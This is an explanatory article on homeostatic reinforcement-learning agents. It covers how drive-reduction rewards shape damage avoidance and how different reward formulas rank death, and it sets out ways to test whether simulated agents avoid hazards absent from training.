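# Testing whether homeostatic agents avoid hazards they never met in training

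## What is a homeostatic agent, and how does it learn to avoid damage?

A homeostatic agent is an artificial agent whose reward depends on the condition of its own body. This body is usually simulated and has a few internal variables, such as energy, temperature or tissue integrity, each with a target value called a set point. An action earns a positive reward if it brings the variables closer to their set points and a negative reward if it pushes them away. The name comes from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as core temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

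Homeostatic agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Usually the designer writes the reward by hand, such as a point for every metre a robot walks. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the state of the agent's body instead. Nobody has to label fire as bad, because fire burns tissue and losing tissue lowers the reward. In simulation, such agents learn to avoid what damages them. It is less clear what they have learned when they do so, and asking that question properly requires examining the agent's parts separately.

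### The body and its limits

*EVAAA* is a 3D virtual world for training and testing homeostatic agents, presented by Sungwoo Lee and colleagues in 2025. Its agents have a typical set of internal variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue integrity. An agent must keep each variable within its viability bounds, the limits beyond which the agent dies and the episode (one run of the simulation) ends. To do this, it needs interoception, the ability to observe its own internal variables as opposed to the outside world.

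Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, built a complete homeostatic agent, a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints that roams a walled field and eats red and blue food balls. At every step it receives 69 numbers, of which 27 describe its posture and joints, 40 give the distances to nearby food, and two provide interoception, the levels of a "red" and a "blue" nutrient in its body. In the basic version, both nutrients run down with time, both have a set point of 0, and the animal dies if either leaves the range from −1 to 1. It is rewarded for keeping the two levels near zero, with small penalties for leaning over and for effort. With this reward, it learned to walk, find food and pick the colour it was short of.

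### Drive and the reward for reducing it

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that bodily needs produce a drive, and that whatever reduces the drive works as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave this idea the mathematical form that later homeostatic agents use. They write the state of the body as a list of variables $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$ with set points $h_1^*, \dots, h_N^*$, and define the drive as

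$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|h_i^{*}-h_i\right|^{n}}$$

The drive is the $m$-th root of the sum of the variables' distances from their set points, each raised to the power $n$. It is zero when every variable is at its set point and grows as any of them moves away in either direction. The numbers $m$ and $n$ set its shape. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that with $m = n = 2$ the drive is ordinary straight-line distance. With $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, it is the sum of the squared deviations, the form used for the four-legged animal.

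If an outcome changes the body by an amount $K$, the reward is the drive before the change minus the drive after it:

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

The drive-reduction reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one step to the next, so it is negative when the drive rises. For example, an agent might have a single internal variable, tissue integrity, with a set point of 1.0 and a drive equal to the squared deviation from that set point. If the agent steps into a fire when its integrity is 1.0 and the fire lowers it to 0.7, then $K = -0.3$. The drive rises from 0 to $(1.0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$, and the reward is −0.09. If the agent steps into the fire again before it has healed, its integrity falls to 0.4 and the drive rises from 0.09 to 0.36. The reward is then −0.27, a penalty three times as large for the same loss of integrity, because the agent was already injured.

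The agent is also rewarded for healing. Recovery from 0.7 to 1.0 gives a reward of +0.09, which exactly cancels the penalty for the first burn, so an agent that gave equal weight to all future rewards would have no reason to stay out of a fire from which it could recover. Keramati and Gutkin address this with discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the whole recovery comes ten steps after the burn, the recovery reward is discounted to about 0.031 at the moment of the burn, and the total for the episode is −0.059.

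Keramati and Gutkin prove that, among paths that end back at the set point, an agent collects the most reward by keeping its later deviations as small and brief as it can. The discounted sum of rewards equals the starting drive minus $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted sum of the drives that follow, and the agent cannot change its starting drive. The formula has no separate term for death.

### How one burn changes a value

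A reward of −0.09 arrives with the burn, too late to prevent it. To avoid the next one the agent needs an estimate of what is coming, and the value function supplies it. This is a learned estimate of the future reward, discounted as above, that follows from a state or an action. Call the value of approaching the fire $V$, and let it start at 0. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after each step by a fraction of its error:

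$$V \leftarrow V+\alpha\,\left[\,r+\gamma V' - V\,\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $V'$ is the estimated value of the situation that comes next. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, and let $V'$ be 0, since the agent has learned nothing yet about life after a burn. The update gives $0 + 0.5 \times (-0.09 + 0 - 0) = -0.045$. A second burn, after a full recovery and with $V'$ still at 0, takes the value to −0.0675. Walking round the fire still has a value of 0, so an agent that picks the option with the higher value now walks round. (Real training needs far more burns than this, because a neural network changes only slightly with each update.)

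Low values also spread to earlier situations. Suppose the agent sees an orange glow one step before it reaches the flames. That step does no damage, so its reward is 0, but it leads to a situation now worth −0.0675. The same update, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, gives the glow a value of about −0.03. The glow now discourages the agent from going further, even though light has never hurt it. This is useful where glow means fire, but it also makes the agent's caution depend on the glow.

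In this process, the agent learns only from what has happened to it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) notes that standard value estimates in general depend on visiting states directly. A neural network generalizes somewhat, since it also assigns values to sights that only resemble those it has met. Keramati and Gutkin also accept that learning requires experience, but they simulated agents that avoided extreme internal states the agents had never reached.

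### Reward, value and policy before something new

Saying that a homeostatic agent "is motivated to avoid damage" can refer to several mechanisms, and an agent can have one without the others. For example, an agent trained only with fires might encounter a pool of acid that, like fire, lowers its tissue integrity by 0.3.

The reward rule needs no training to deal with acid. The moment the agent steps in, the drive rises to 0.09 and the reward is −0.09, just as with fire. The rule covers every cause of damage there could be, provided that the damage reaches one of the internal variables. (Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. A poison that moved no monitored variable would produce no punishment at all.)

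The agent learned its value function, by contrast, from encounters with fire. Its estimate for acid is whatever the network computes for a shiny green surface, which may well be high if green things were food in training. The policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, comes from the same training and may lead the agent straight into the acid. So the reward rule correctly scores acid as harmful, but only at first contact, the first time the hazard affects the agent.

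In simple agents, the policy picks the action with the highest value. Yoshida and colleagues' animal has separate networks for value and policy, and its training algorithm makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than the value network estimated. After training, only the policy network controls the legs.

### What remains when learning stops

Researchers often test an agent with frozen weights, meaning that its network no longer learns. The simulator can still compute a reward of −0.09 for the acid, but this reward doesn't update the weights. The agent's behaviour can still change, because its policy still receives interoception as an input. If the agent learned in training to retreat and rest when its integrity was low, it will probably do so after an acid burn too.

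Yoshida and colleagues ran a test of this kind by fixing the parameters of their animals and then changing the food so that red and blue balls contained the same mixture of the two nutrients. When the mixture was mostly red, the basic version of the animal took in more red nutrient than the theory predicted. The researchers' explanation is that animals short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had in training, although those balls now held little of it. If so, interoception still guided the policy, but through an association that no longer held. The test changed the content of a familiar food rather than introducing a new hazard, and the researchers inferred their explanation from the intake curves.

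An internal reading does not by itself change what an agent does. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent that could either eat or pass food to a partner who had no other supply. The agent rarely passed food when it could observe the partner's energy but had no reward tied to it. It learned to share when the partner's drive was added to its own at half weight. A reading can also influence behavior without a homeostatic reward. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), an agent's bodily needs set how precisely it observed different things, with no homeostatic reward involved in that process. This agent had roughly twice the survival of one that spread the same total precision evenly.

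Memory also lets an agent's behaviour change while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in its activity. Yoshida (2025) points out that a homeostatic agent's reward is a function of its interoceptive readings, so a recurrent agent that receives those readings implicitly receives its reward too, and training might teach it to adapt without further weight changes.

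*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) shows that a simple memory of pain can lengthen a simulated career. The simulation follows 2,000 floor layers whose knees wear out at different, hidden rates, and the agent's parameters stay fixed during each career. An agent that feels no pain works to age 55.2 on average. One that feels pain but forgets it after the day reaches 56.2, and one that remembers how much each kind of work has hurt reaches 59.6.

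Maass's agent treats pain as a limit on the work it may choose, whereas a homeostatic agent would treat it as a loss of reward, but Maass's result suggests a risk for both. The agent counts work it has not tried as painless. Maass proves that when the limit restricts its choice, such an agent moves to the highest-reward work whose pain it does not yet know, however painful that work really is. Memory protects the agent only after it has met a hazard, and having no bad memory of the hazard can lead the agent into it.

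### Agents that predict

The agents described so far are model-free, meaning they learn values and policies from the rewards they receive, without explicitly predicting what an action will do. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of an action, possibly including the effect on the agent's own body. Keramati and Gutkin describe both kinds. In their model-based version, the agent predicts the outcome $\hat{K}$ of an action and calculates the reward, $D(H) - D(H+\hat{K})$, before it acts.

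In the fire example, the agent has learned that fire reduces its integrity by 0.3. If its integrity is now 0.7, it can calculate that another burn would bring a penalty of 0.27, even if it has never been burned while injured. A model-free agent would need that experience, or a lucky generalisation from burns it suffered while healthy.

The advantage shrinks with the acid, because the calculation needs a $\hat{K}$ for acid and a model trained only on fires has no reliable one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin describe an intermediate, "partially model-based" agent that has a model of how its internal state behaves and which states it prefers, but no model of the outside world. It could calculate precisely how bad a loss of 0.3 would be, but not predict that the pool would cause one. A world model helps with an unmet hazard, a source of damage that the agent never encountered in training, only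 if something the agent can perceive allows the right prediction.

An agent's training method also doesn't show whether it uses a world model. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) hypothesize that recurrent homeostatic agents may form a world model inside the network even when their training is model-free. They base this on earlier experiments in which recurrent model-free agents behaved like model-based ones.

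Suppose a designer trains two agents in a field where fire is the only danger. The glow-avoiding agent has cue-bound values, meaning that it learned to assign low values to sights that accompanied damage. The damage-predicting agent has a survival disposition, a tendency to act against anything it can tell is a threat to its viability. Both agents walk round every fire and keep their tissue integrity near 1.0, so their training scores don't distinguish them. The designer then adds a pool of acid. At its edge, a crate made of the same material as the agents' bodies is dissolving. The glow-avoiding agent sees nothing orange and walks in. The damage-predicting agent predicts from the crate that the acid would damage its body, so it goes round. We can't tell from a real homeostatic agent's record with fire which of the two it resembles.

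## Does a reward for internal balance make death bad?

Whether an agent rewarded for internal balance treats death as the worst outcome depends on the reward formula and on whether dying changes its internal variables. Two formulas that look nearly the same can rank life and death in opposite orders, and neither penalizes a death that leaves those variables unchanged.

### What the equivalence proof covers

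The main theoretical reason to expect drive-reduction reward to protect an agent is the proof by Keramati and Gutkin that links high reward to small deviations. It takes only a few lines. With $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the discounted sum of rewards is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\dots$$

$D_1$ appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and a factor of $\gamma$, which leaves $-(1-\gamma)D_1$. The same happens to each later drive, so the sum becomes

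$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t = D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

Since $D_0$ is fixed and $1-\gamma$ is positive, the path with the highest reward is the path with the lowest discounted sum of drives.

Without discounting, $1-\gamma$ is zero and only the first and last drives count, so a burn that heals would not lower the total reward. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk between two points on a hill, where height stands for drive. If the walker earns a point for every metre of descent and loses one for every metre of climb, all routes earn the same total. A walker who discounts does best by going down at once and climbing back as late as possible.

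The proof also applies only to paths that end at the set point. The last drive on a path has no next step to offset part of it, so it enters the sum once, at full weight. This makes no difference in the proof, because the drive at the set point is zero. But an agent that starves or burns to death ends its path somewhere else, so the proof doesn't cover it. Yoshida and colleagues define the paths in the same way in their 2025 restatement. Summaries can easily omit this condition. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), for example, describes the result simply as an equivalence between maximising discounted rewards and minimising discounted drives.

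### The value of living and the value of dying

The formula also holds for an endless life, which has no last step. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ then add up to 1, so the second term is a weighted average of all the drives to come, with the near future counting most. Call this average $\bar D$. The value of living on is

$$D_0-\bar D$$

that is, the present drive minus the average drive ahead. At the set point $D_0$ is zero, so the value of living can never be above zero. A perfect life is worth exactly 0, and any future hunger or injury makes it worth less. When an episode ends, the usual convention in reinforcement learning is to give everything afterwards a value of 0 too. An agent at the set point can thus expect nothing better from life than what the convention assigns to being dead.

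Under drive reduction, death is bad because drive rises on the way to it. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that the drive at the viability bound is 1, and that the agent has a lasting drive of 0.25, perhaps because food is always a little short. If the agent lives on, its drive never changes, so its rewards are all 0 and add up to 0. If it crosses the bound in one step, it receives $0.25-1=-0.75$ and no further reward, which is 0.75 worse than living.

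Drive-reduction reward scores death as if the body stayed forever in the condition in which it died. A drive that stayed at 1 forever would also have an average of 1, so it would also give $0.25-1=-0.75$.

If the reward is instead minus the drive after each step, the agent still does best by keeping its drives low. But living on now brings −0.25 at every step, for a discounted total of $-0.25/(1-0.9)=-2.5$, while dying brings a single −1, so dying is better by 1.5 under this reward. Early termination breaks the equivalence between the two rewards, because the agent reduces its drives more by living but accumulates a smaller sum of drives by dying.

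*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. It defines death as the end of all observations and actions, and shows that for a reward-maximising agent this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. If all rewards are zero or positive, and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, the agent seeks death whenever an action is certain to cause it. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make a self-preserving agent suicidal, but it doesn't affect the behaviour of an agent that cannot die.

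Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward from examples of expert behaviour, have run into the same problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term "termination bias" for cases where negative rewards lead an agent to end the episode as soon as it can. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two designed to detect this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or leave early for a final state. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well in the −1 task and badly in the +1 task.

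A reward equal to minus the drive is never positive, so dying can raise an agent's total reward by ending the penalties. A reward for reducing the drive can be positive or negative, and the balance shifts with the agent's condition. For the four-legged animal of Yoshida and colleagues, the main reward is 100 times the fall in drive. An unfed animal loses 0.00015 of each nutrient per step, so it takes about 6,700 steps to starve from the set point to the bound at −1. Suppose one nutrient stands at −0.99 and the other is on target. Another step without food brings a penalty of about 0.03, and the penalty for the step that finally kills the animal is hardly larger. Eating a food ball of the right colour would earn about 19. Death therefore brings no special punishment, but a starving animal that dies loses the large rewards it could have earned by recovering.

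Death would also end the animal's penalties for posture and effort, but these are harmless if they are small. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that when an episode can end in several ways, excessive penalties may push an agent toward the quickest ending.

### Silent death

So far, death has resulted from changes in the internal variables. Suppose instead that the field contains a pit, and that the simulator ends the episode as soon as the agent steps in, leaving energy, temperature and tissue integrity unchanged. This is a silent death, meaning that a hazard ends the episode without changing any internal variable. The drive is the same before and after the step, so the drive-reduction reward is 0, and no further reward follows.

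If an agent is at its set point and its drive will average 0.05 over the rest of its life, living is worth −0.05 and the pit is worth 0. An agent that estimated both values correctly would step in. For a hungry agent with a drive of 0.25 and the same future average, living is worth +0.20, so it would walk around the pit. The healthy agent therefore has less reason to avoid the pit than the hungry one that can still find food.

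The table compares the two formulas and three modified versions in the earlier example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a lasting drive of 0.25.

| Reward | Living on | Dying at the bound | Silent death |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drive reduction | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Minus the drive | −2.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Minus the drive, plus 0.2 for each step survived | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Drive reduction, plus 0.2 for each step survived | 2 | −0.75 | 0 |
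| Drive reduction, minus 1 at death | 0 | −1.75 | −1 |

### Penalties for dying and rewards for staying alive

The simplest repair is a terminal penalty, a fixed amount that the designer subtracts whenever the agent dies, whatever the cause. With drive reduction, a penalty slightly above 1 would make any endless life within the bounds better than immediate death in this example, because the average drive ahead can't exceed 1 and the drive at death can't be below 0. When the reward is minus the drive, the penalty must be larger, and its size depends on the discount. To make silent death worse than a lasting drive of 0.25, the penalty must exceed 2.25 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 24.75 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, where the rewards for living total −25.

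Another repair adds a bonus to the reward for each step the agent survives, and the size of the bonus matters here too. With minus-the-drive reward, a bonus of 0.1 gives living a value of −1.5, which is still worse than dying at the bound. A bonus of 0.2 makes living better than dying at the bound but still worse than silent death. Living is the best option only when the bonus is above 0.225.

However, a bonus for staying alive is a poor substitute for homeostatic reward. *A Generic Model of Motivation in Artificial Animals Based on Reinforcement Learning*, a student thesis by Kleve and Ferrari (2022), compared homeostatic rewards with a reward only for staying alive, and the homeostatic rewards performed better. One likely reason is that a constant reward for each step alive gives an agent no sign that it is starving until it dies, whereas a homeostatic agent's drive rises from the first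 missed meal.

Both repairs also use information that a drive doesn't contain. The simulator has to signal that the agent has died, even if every internal variable looks normal.

### Deriving the reward from survival

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, started from survival as the goal and worked back to a reward. The agent's aim is to maximise its multi-step survival probability, the probability of still being alive after a given number of steps. Yoshida softened the viability bounds, so that a body in poor condition has a lower chance of surviving the next step instead of dying at a sharp line. The chance of surviving a whole path is the product of the chances at each step. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and a sum over steps is what reinforcement learning maximises. The reward at each step is therefore

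$$r_t=\log P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, including the state of the body. A step that the agent is sure to survive earns 0, and a step with an even chance of death earns −0.69. Certain death would earn minus infinity, which is why the formula requires every survival probability to be above zero.

Yoshida shows that maximising the reward for internal balance maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, not the probability itself, so it can favour a policy with a lower chance of survival. Suppose one option always gives a 0.5 chance of survival, and another gives 0.9 or 0.2 with equal likelihood. The second has the better overall chance, 0.55, but its average log-probability is −0.86, against −0.69 for the first. Maximising the bound selects the first option, so the reward makes an agent more risk-averse than maximising its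 chance of survival would.

Yoshida tested the reward in a grid of nine squares containing food and poison. The agent's battery lost one unit per step and gained five from food. Its chance of surviving a step was highest at a battery level of 60, and eating poison halved it. The agent wasn't told which object was which. Every 1,000 training episodes, Yoshida froze its parameters and ran 1,000 test episodes. Survival times grew with training, and the median number of poison objects eaten was zero. An agent acting at random could not last beyond 25 steps.

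The poison did not change the battery level, so a drive computed from the battery alone would not have penalized it. The survival reward did penalize it, because the survival function had a separate entry for poison. Yoshida assumes that the agent or its body already knows this function, and suggests that evolution could provide it. Like the pit, a hazard missing from the function would go unpenalized.

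In the grid, the battery's part of the reward is $-(E-60)^2/1000$, where $E$ is the battery level. This is minus a squared distance from a set point, which is minus a drive. Keramati and Gutkin had made a related connection by proposing to read the drive as the negative log-probability of finding the body in a given state. A reward of this form brings back the danger of negative rewards if training stops adding them up at death. Yoshida's derivation adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, but the experiment ended each episode when the agent died.

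In this grid the danger was small. With Yoshida's discount of 0.95, an endless life at a battery level of 55 would bring a total penalty of only 0.5, less than the 0.69 for one mouthful of poison. At a battery level of 40 with no way to recharge, the penalty for living would be 8, and poison could become the better option.

*Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) extended the survival-probability approach to environments with visual input. The agents again learned to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable.

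### Which definition works best?

*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared homeostatic reward definitions from earlier studies in an agent that controlled its own movements continuously. Rewards based on the change in drive between steps performed best. This is a good reason to use drive reduction, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which drive reduction keeps an agent away from the bound without an added penalty.

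Learning speed could also explain the result. Yoshida noted in 2016 that two rewards can have the same best policy and still differ in how fast an agent learns it. Under drive reduction, a meal brings a positive reward even if the agent is still hungry afterwards, so the agent can tell at once that the step helped. If the reward is instead minus the drive, the same meal brings a slightly smaller penalty than the step before. A high score for keeping the body stable doesn't show how an agent would value a death that left its body unchanged.

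### Adding a new lethal state to a test

If agents trained on drive reduction walk into a pit that a tester has added to their world, they may have failed to recognise it as lethal. But even an agent that predicted the result perfectly might have had no reason to avoid the pit, because its reward never made silent death worse than living. Acid that drives tissue integrity down to its bound over several steps is a fairer test, because dying that way does lower the agent's reward.

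A terminal penalty can also make the pit a fair test, but only if it is applied during training, before the weights are frozen. Even then, if the agent was penalized only when it starved, it may have learned nothing except that low energy is dangerous.

Deaths that give no warning are also hard to learn to avoid. Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment by weighing every computable hypothesis. The longer AIXI survives, the lower it estimates its chance of dying on its current path, and in the limit this estimate falls to zero whatever the true risk. It may still consider other actions deadly. Simulated agents usually die and restart many times in training, so they can learn from those deaths, but they have no comparable experience to learn from when a hazard gives no warning and was absent from training.

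The agents' starting condition also matters. Under plain drive reduction, the incentive to avoid death is weakest when an agent starts healthy, though testers often have good reason to start it that way. An agent that starts hungry, with food within reach, would lose more reward by dying. If the reward is minus the drive, the tester should also check how bad life in the test world is. When food is scarce and the agent can't recover, dying early may give it more total reward than surviving.

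## What counts as a hazard the agent has never met?

A pool of acid is an unmet hazard only for an agent that never touched acid in training, so the same test can be new to one agent and familiar to another. For example, training in *EVAAA* runs through four levels that introduce resources, obstacles and predators, according to the research team's press release on AlphaGalileo, *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*. A predator is an unmet hazard for an agent whose training stopped before predators appeared, but not for one that finished. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that when novelty depends on experience, researchers can't truly compare two agents on the "same" novelty unless the agents have had identical experiences.

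A test can also be new without including a hazard the agent has never met. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions that did not occur in training, but these may differ only in the maze or the colour of the walls.

### Sorting hazards by what has changed

Researchers who build detectors for unfamiliar situations sort those situations by which part of the system changed. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) separate sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes (dust on a robot's camera), from semantic anomalies, which change how the world works (a change in gravity). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such detectors, has separate tests for anomalies in observations, actions and dynamics (the rules by which one state leads to the next).

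For a homeostatic agent it also matters whether the harm lowers the reward and whether the agent can perceive it in advance.

| What is new | Example | Does the harm lower the reward? | What can the agent perceive in advance? | What survival would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The place of a familiar hazard | Fire in a new maze | Yes, on contact | The usual glow | It recognises fire outside the training mazes | It recognises fire poorly, or only in familiar places |
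| An object that damages a monitored variable | Acid | Yes, on contact | The pool, and perhaps a cue to its effect | With a cue, possibly an inference; without one, caution or luck | With a cue, a missed threat; without one, nothing |
| The body's dynamics | Heat loss at twice the usual rate | Yes, as the body cools | Nothing at first, then faster-changing readings | It adjusts, or its old habits left enough margin | It relies on timing that suited the old body |
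| The lethal state | Death at a mild chill | Only by the usual amount for that chill | Its temperature, but not the new limit | It stays near its set point anyway | Very little |
| Damage to a variable it does not sense | Wear in an unmonitored joint | Usually not | Nothing, unless its movement suffers | Luck, or a response to side effects | Very little |

Safety tests often move a familiar hazard to a new place. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents in small grids, each with one square of lava. The training and test grids followed the same rules and differed only in their starting arrangement, because the researchers wanted to know whether agents avoid dangers they have already encountered. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020) gives its agents new tasks but assumes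 that the hazardous states are the same in all of them. An agent could do perfectly in either kind of test and still fail to avoid a new kind of hazard, such as acid.

A tester can change an object's appearance and its effect separately. If the tester paints the flames blue, the agent faces a familiar hazard that looks new. Acid is new in both respects. A familiar food that has become poisonous still looks safe, so an agent that eats it is acting on evidence that was good until the food changed. A hazard can also become harmless. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit that alters the rules of a grid world partway through an experiment, includes lava that stops being harmful. An agent that keeps walking round the lava loses a little time and can't discover the change without touching it.

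Whether a new object gives a warning also depends on the agent's senses. *EVAAA*'s agents can see, smell, and sense collisions and temperature. A hot rock of unfamiliar shape could warn such an agent before contact by heating the air around it, but a cold, corrosive rock would give no such warning.

### Changes inside the body

Suppose an agent's temperature falls by 0.01 per step outdoors, shelter is 30 steps away, and the agent dies if its temperature falls 0.5 below the set point. In training it reaches shelter with a deficit of 0.3. If the tester doubles the rate of heat loss, the agent dies after 25 steps, five steps short of shelter. The field looks the same, and a single temperature reading doesn't reveal the change. To detect it, the agent has to compare readings over several steps, which requires some memory.

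Slower healing is even harder to notice. The burn in the earlier example carries a penalty of 0.09 and heals all at once ten steps later, for a discounted total of −0.059. If healing takes twenty steps, the discounted value of the recovery is only 0.011, and the total falls to −0.079. The burn itself feels the same. An agent that adjusted well would become more careful with ordinary fire, but it would first have to notice that its wound was taking longer to heal.

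Changing the agent's body is a strong test only if the change goes beyond what training covered. If training varied the rate of heat loss between 0.005 and 0.015, a test at 0.012 uses a new value within the training range. A test at 0.02 measures extrapolation, the term that *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses for settings outside the training limits.

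The change must also matter for survival. In *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) studied a standard problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They gave the controller wrong values for gravity or for the strength of its own push. Over a wide range, these errors didn't affect its performance, even though it never corrected them. A constant sideways force that the controller didn't know about did hurt its performance. A homeostatic agent may likewise survive faster heat loss without changing its behavior, so the tester should first confirm that the agent would die if it kept to its old routine.

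Moving a viability bound is a poor test for another reason. The bounds play no part in the drive, so an agent that used to survive a deficit of 0.4 and now dies at 0.3 gets the same reward and readings as before until it dies. A lethal state that the agent never reached in training is a fairer test. An agent trained only in the cold might die of heat, but its temperature reading and its drive would both rise before it did.

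Damage that the agent can't sense may or may not affect its reward. Wear in an unmonitored joint usually brings no penalty, and if the joint fails and ends the episode, the result is a silent death. A designer could instead compute the reward from the joint's condition but leave that condition out of the agent's observations. The agent could then learn from the penalty during training, but once its weights were frozen, it would receive no sign of the damage.

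Boult and colleagues call a change in the world imperceptible novelty if it leaves the agent's observations within the range of its experience. They note that the agent cannot react to such a change directly. It may still react indirectly, because damage can impair the body's ability to look after itself, which Yoshida and Man call vulnerability. For example, an agent with a worn joint might notice that it takes longer to reach food.

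### The information limit

Suppose that a grey cube and a grey sphere lie in the field. One is food and the other burns. Neither shape appeared in training, and the tester tossed a coin to decide which would be which. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent touches the cube first and $q$ the probability that it touches the sphere first. Otherwise it leaves both alone. The probability that its first contact is a burn is

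$$\tfrac{1}{2}p+\tfrac{1}{2}q=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

Half of all first contacts are burns, whatever the agent's policy. The agent can reduce burns only by touching fewer objects, and then it misses food as often as it avoids a burn. No policy can selectively avoid the harmful object before first contact, so an agent with a perfect survival disposition would fail this test as often as any other agent.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action brings high reward forever and another brings low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which without trying one, so no learning method can guarantee a high reward.

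Touching one of the objects may even be the right choice. Suppose the agent has an energy level of 0.6 and an undamaged body, with set points of 1.0 for both energy and tissue integrity, and its drive is the sum of the squared deviations. The food would restore its energy completely, for a reward of +0.16. The burn would cost 0.3 of its integrity, for a reward of −0.09. If it picks an object at random, its expected immediate reward is

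$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.16)+\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.09)=0.035$$

so it does better by trying one. At an energy level of 0.8 the food would be worth only 0.04, the expected reward would be −0.025, and the agent should leave both alone. If the harmful object destroyed all its tissue, the gamble would be a bad one even at 0.6, with an expected reward of −0.42. But an agent about to starve, with no other food in reach, might still be right to take it. A tester who counts every burn as a failure of self-preservation would be marking some agents down for good decisions.

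The limit also applies to an agent that refuses everything unfamiliar. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can either act, at the risk of unlimited loss, or abstain for a reward of 0. They compare two possible worlds that look alike until the agent acts, and no agent can do well in both. In the harmless world, acting always earns 1. In the harmful world, acting earns less the further a situation is from familiar ones. Suppose there are 100 rounds, every situation is at a distance of 100, and the reward for acting in the harmful world is 1 minus the distance. Always abstaining then earns 100 less than always acting in the harmless world, and acting even once earns 99 less than always abstaining in the harmful world.

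The limit disappears if the agent has another source of information. According to Plaut and colleagues, the usual ways around it assume either that the agent can recover from every error, that it has prior knowledge of what is dangerous, or that it can get help. Animals have some of these advantages. In *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) describe inborn tendencies as a first line of defence and note that watching others' mistakes is far safer than making one's own. In a simulated field, a second agent that recoils from the sphere could give the first agent the information it lacks.

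Resemblance to something familiar can also help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume what they call local generalization: the right action for one situation is nearly right for a similar one. In their model a mentor demonstrates safe actions. Reusing the action shown in situation $x'$ when the agent is in situation $x$ lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

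$$L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the situations and $L$ is a constant. With $L=0.5$, a distance of 0.1 limits the loss to 0.05. At a distance of 2 the limit is 1, which is no protection at all, since a probability can't fall by more than that.

How similar two situations are depends on how they are described. Acid and fire have very different colours, but they are similar if the description includes what happens to nearby objects, because both destroy crates. A cue therefore has to connect the new hazard to something the agent already knows. A skull painted beside an acid pool would be a cue for a human tester, but not for an agent that had never seen a skull.

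Cues can also be unreliable, and the standard for success should allow for this. Suppose a crate dissolves beside one of the two grey objects, and in 80 of 100 layouts that object is the harmful one. If the agent has to choose an object, its best policy is to take the one without the crate, which still leads to 20 burns. Boult and colleagues define regret, the loss compared with a better choice, at the levels of the world, the observations and the agent. World regret compares the agent with an observer who knows everything, and observation regret compares it with the best agent given the same observations. An agent that follows this policy has world regret but no observation regret, so other agents should be compared with its 20 burns.

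### Before contact, after contact and with further learning

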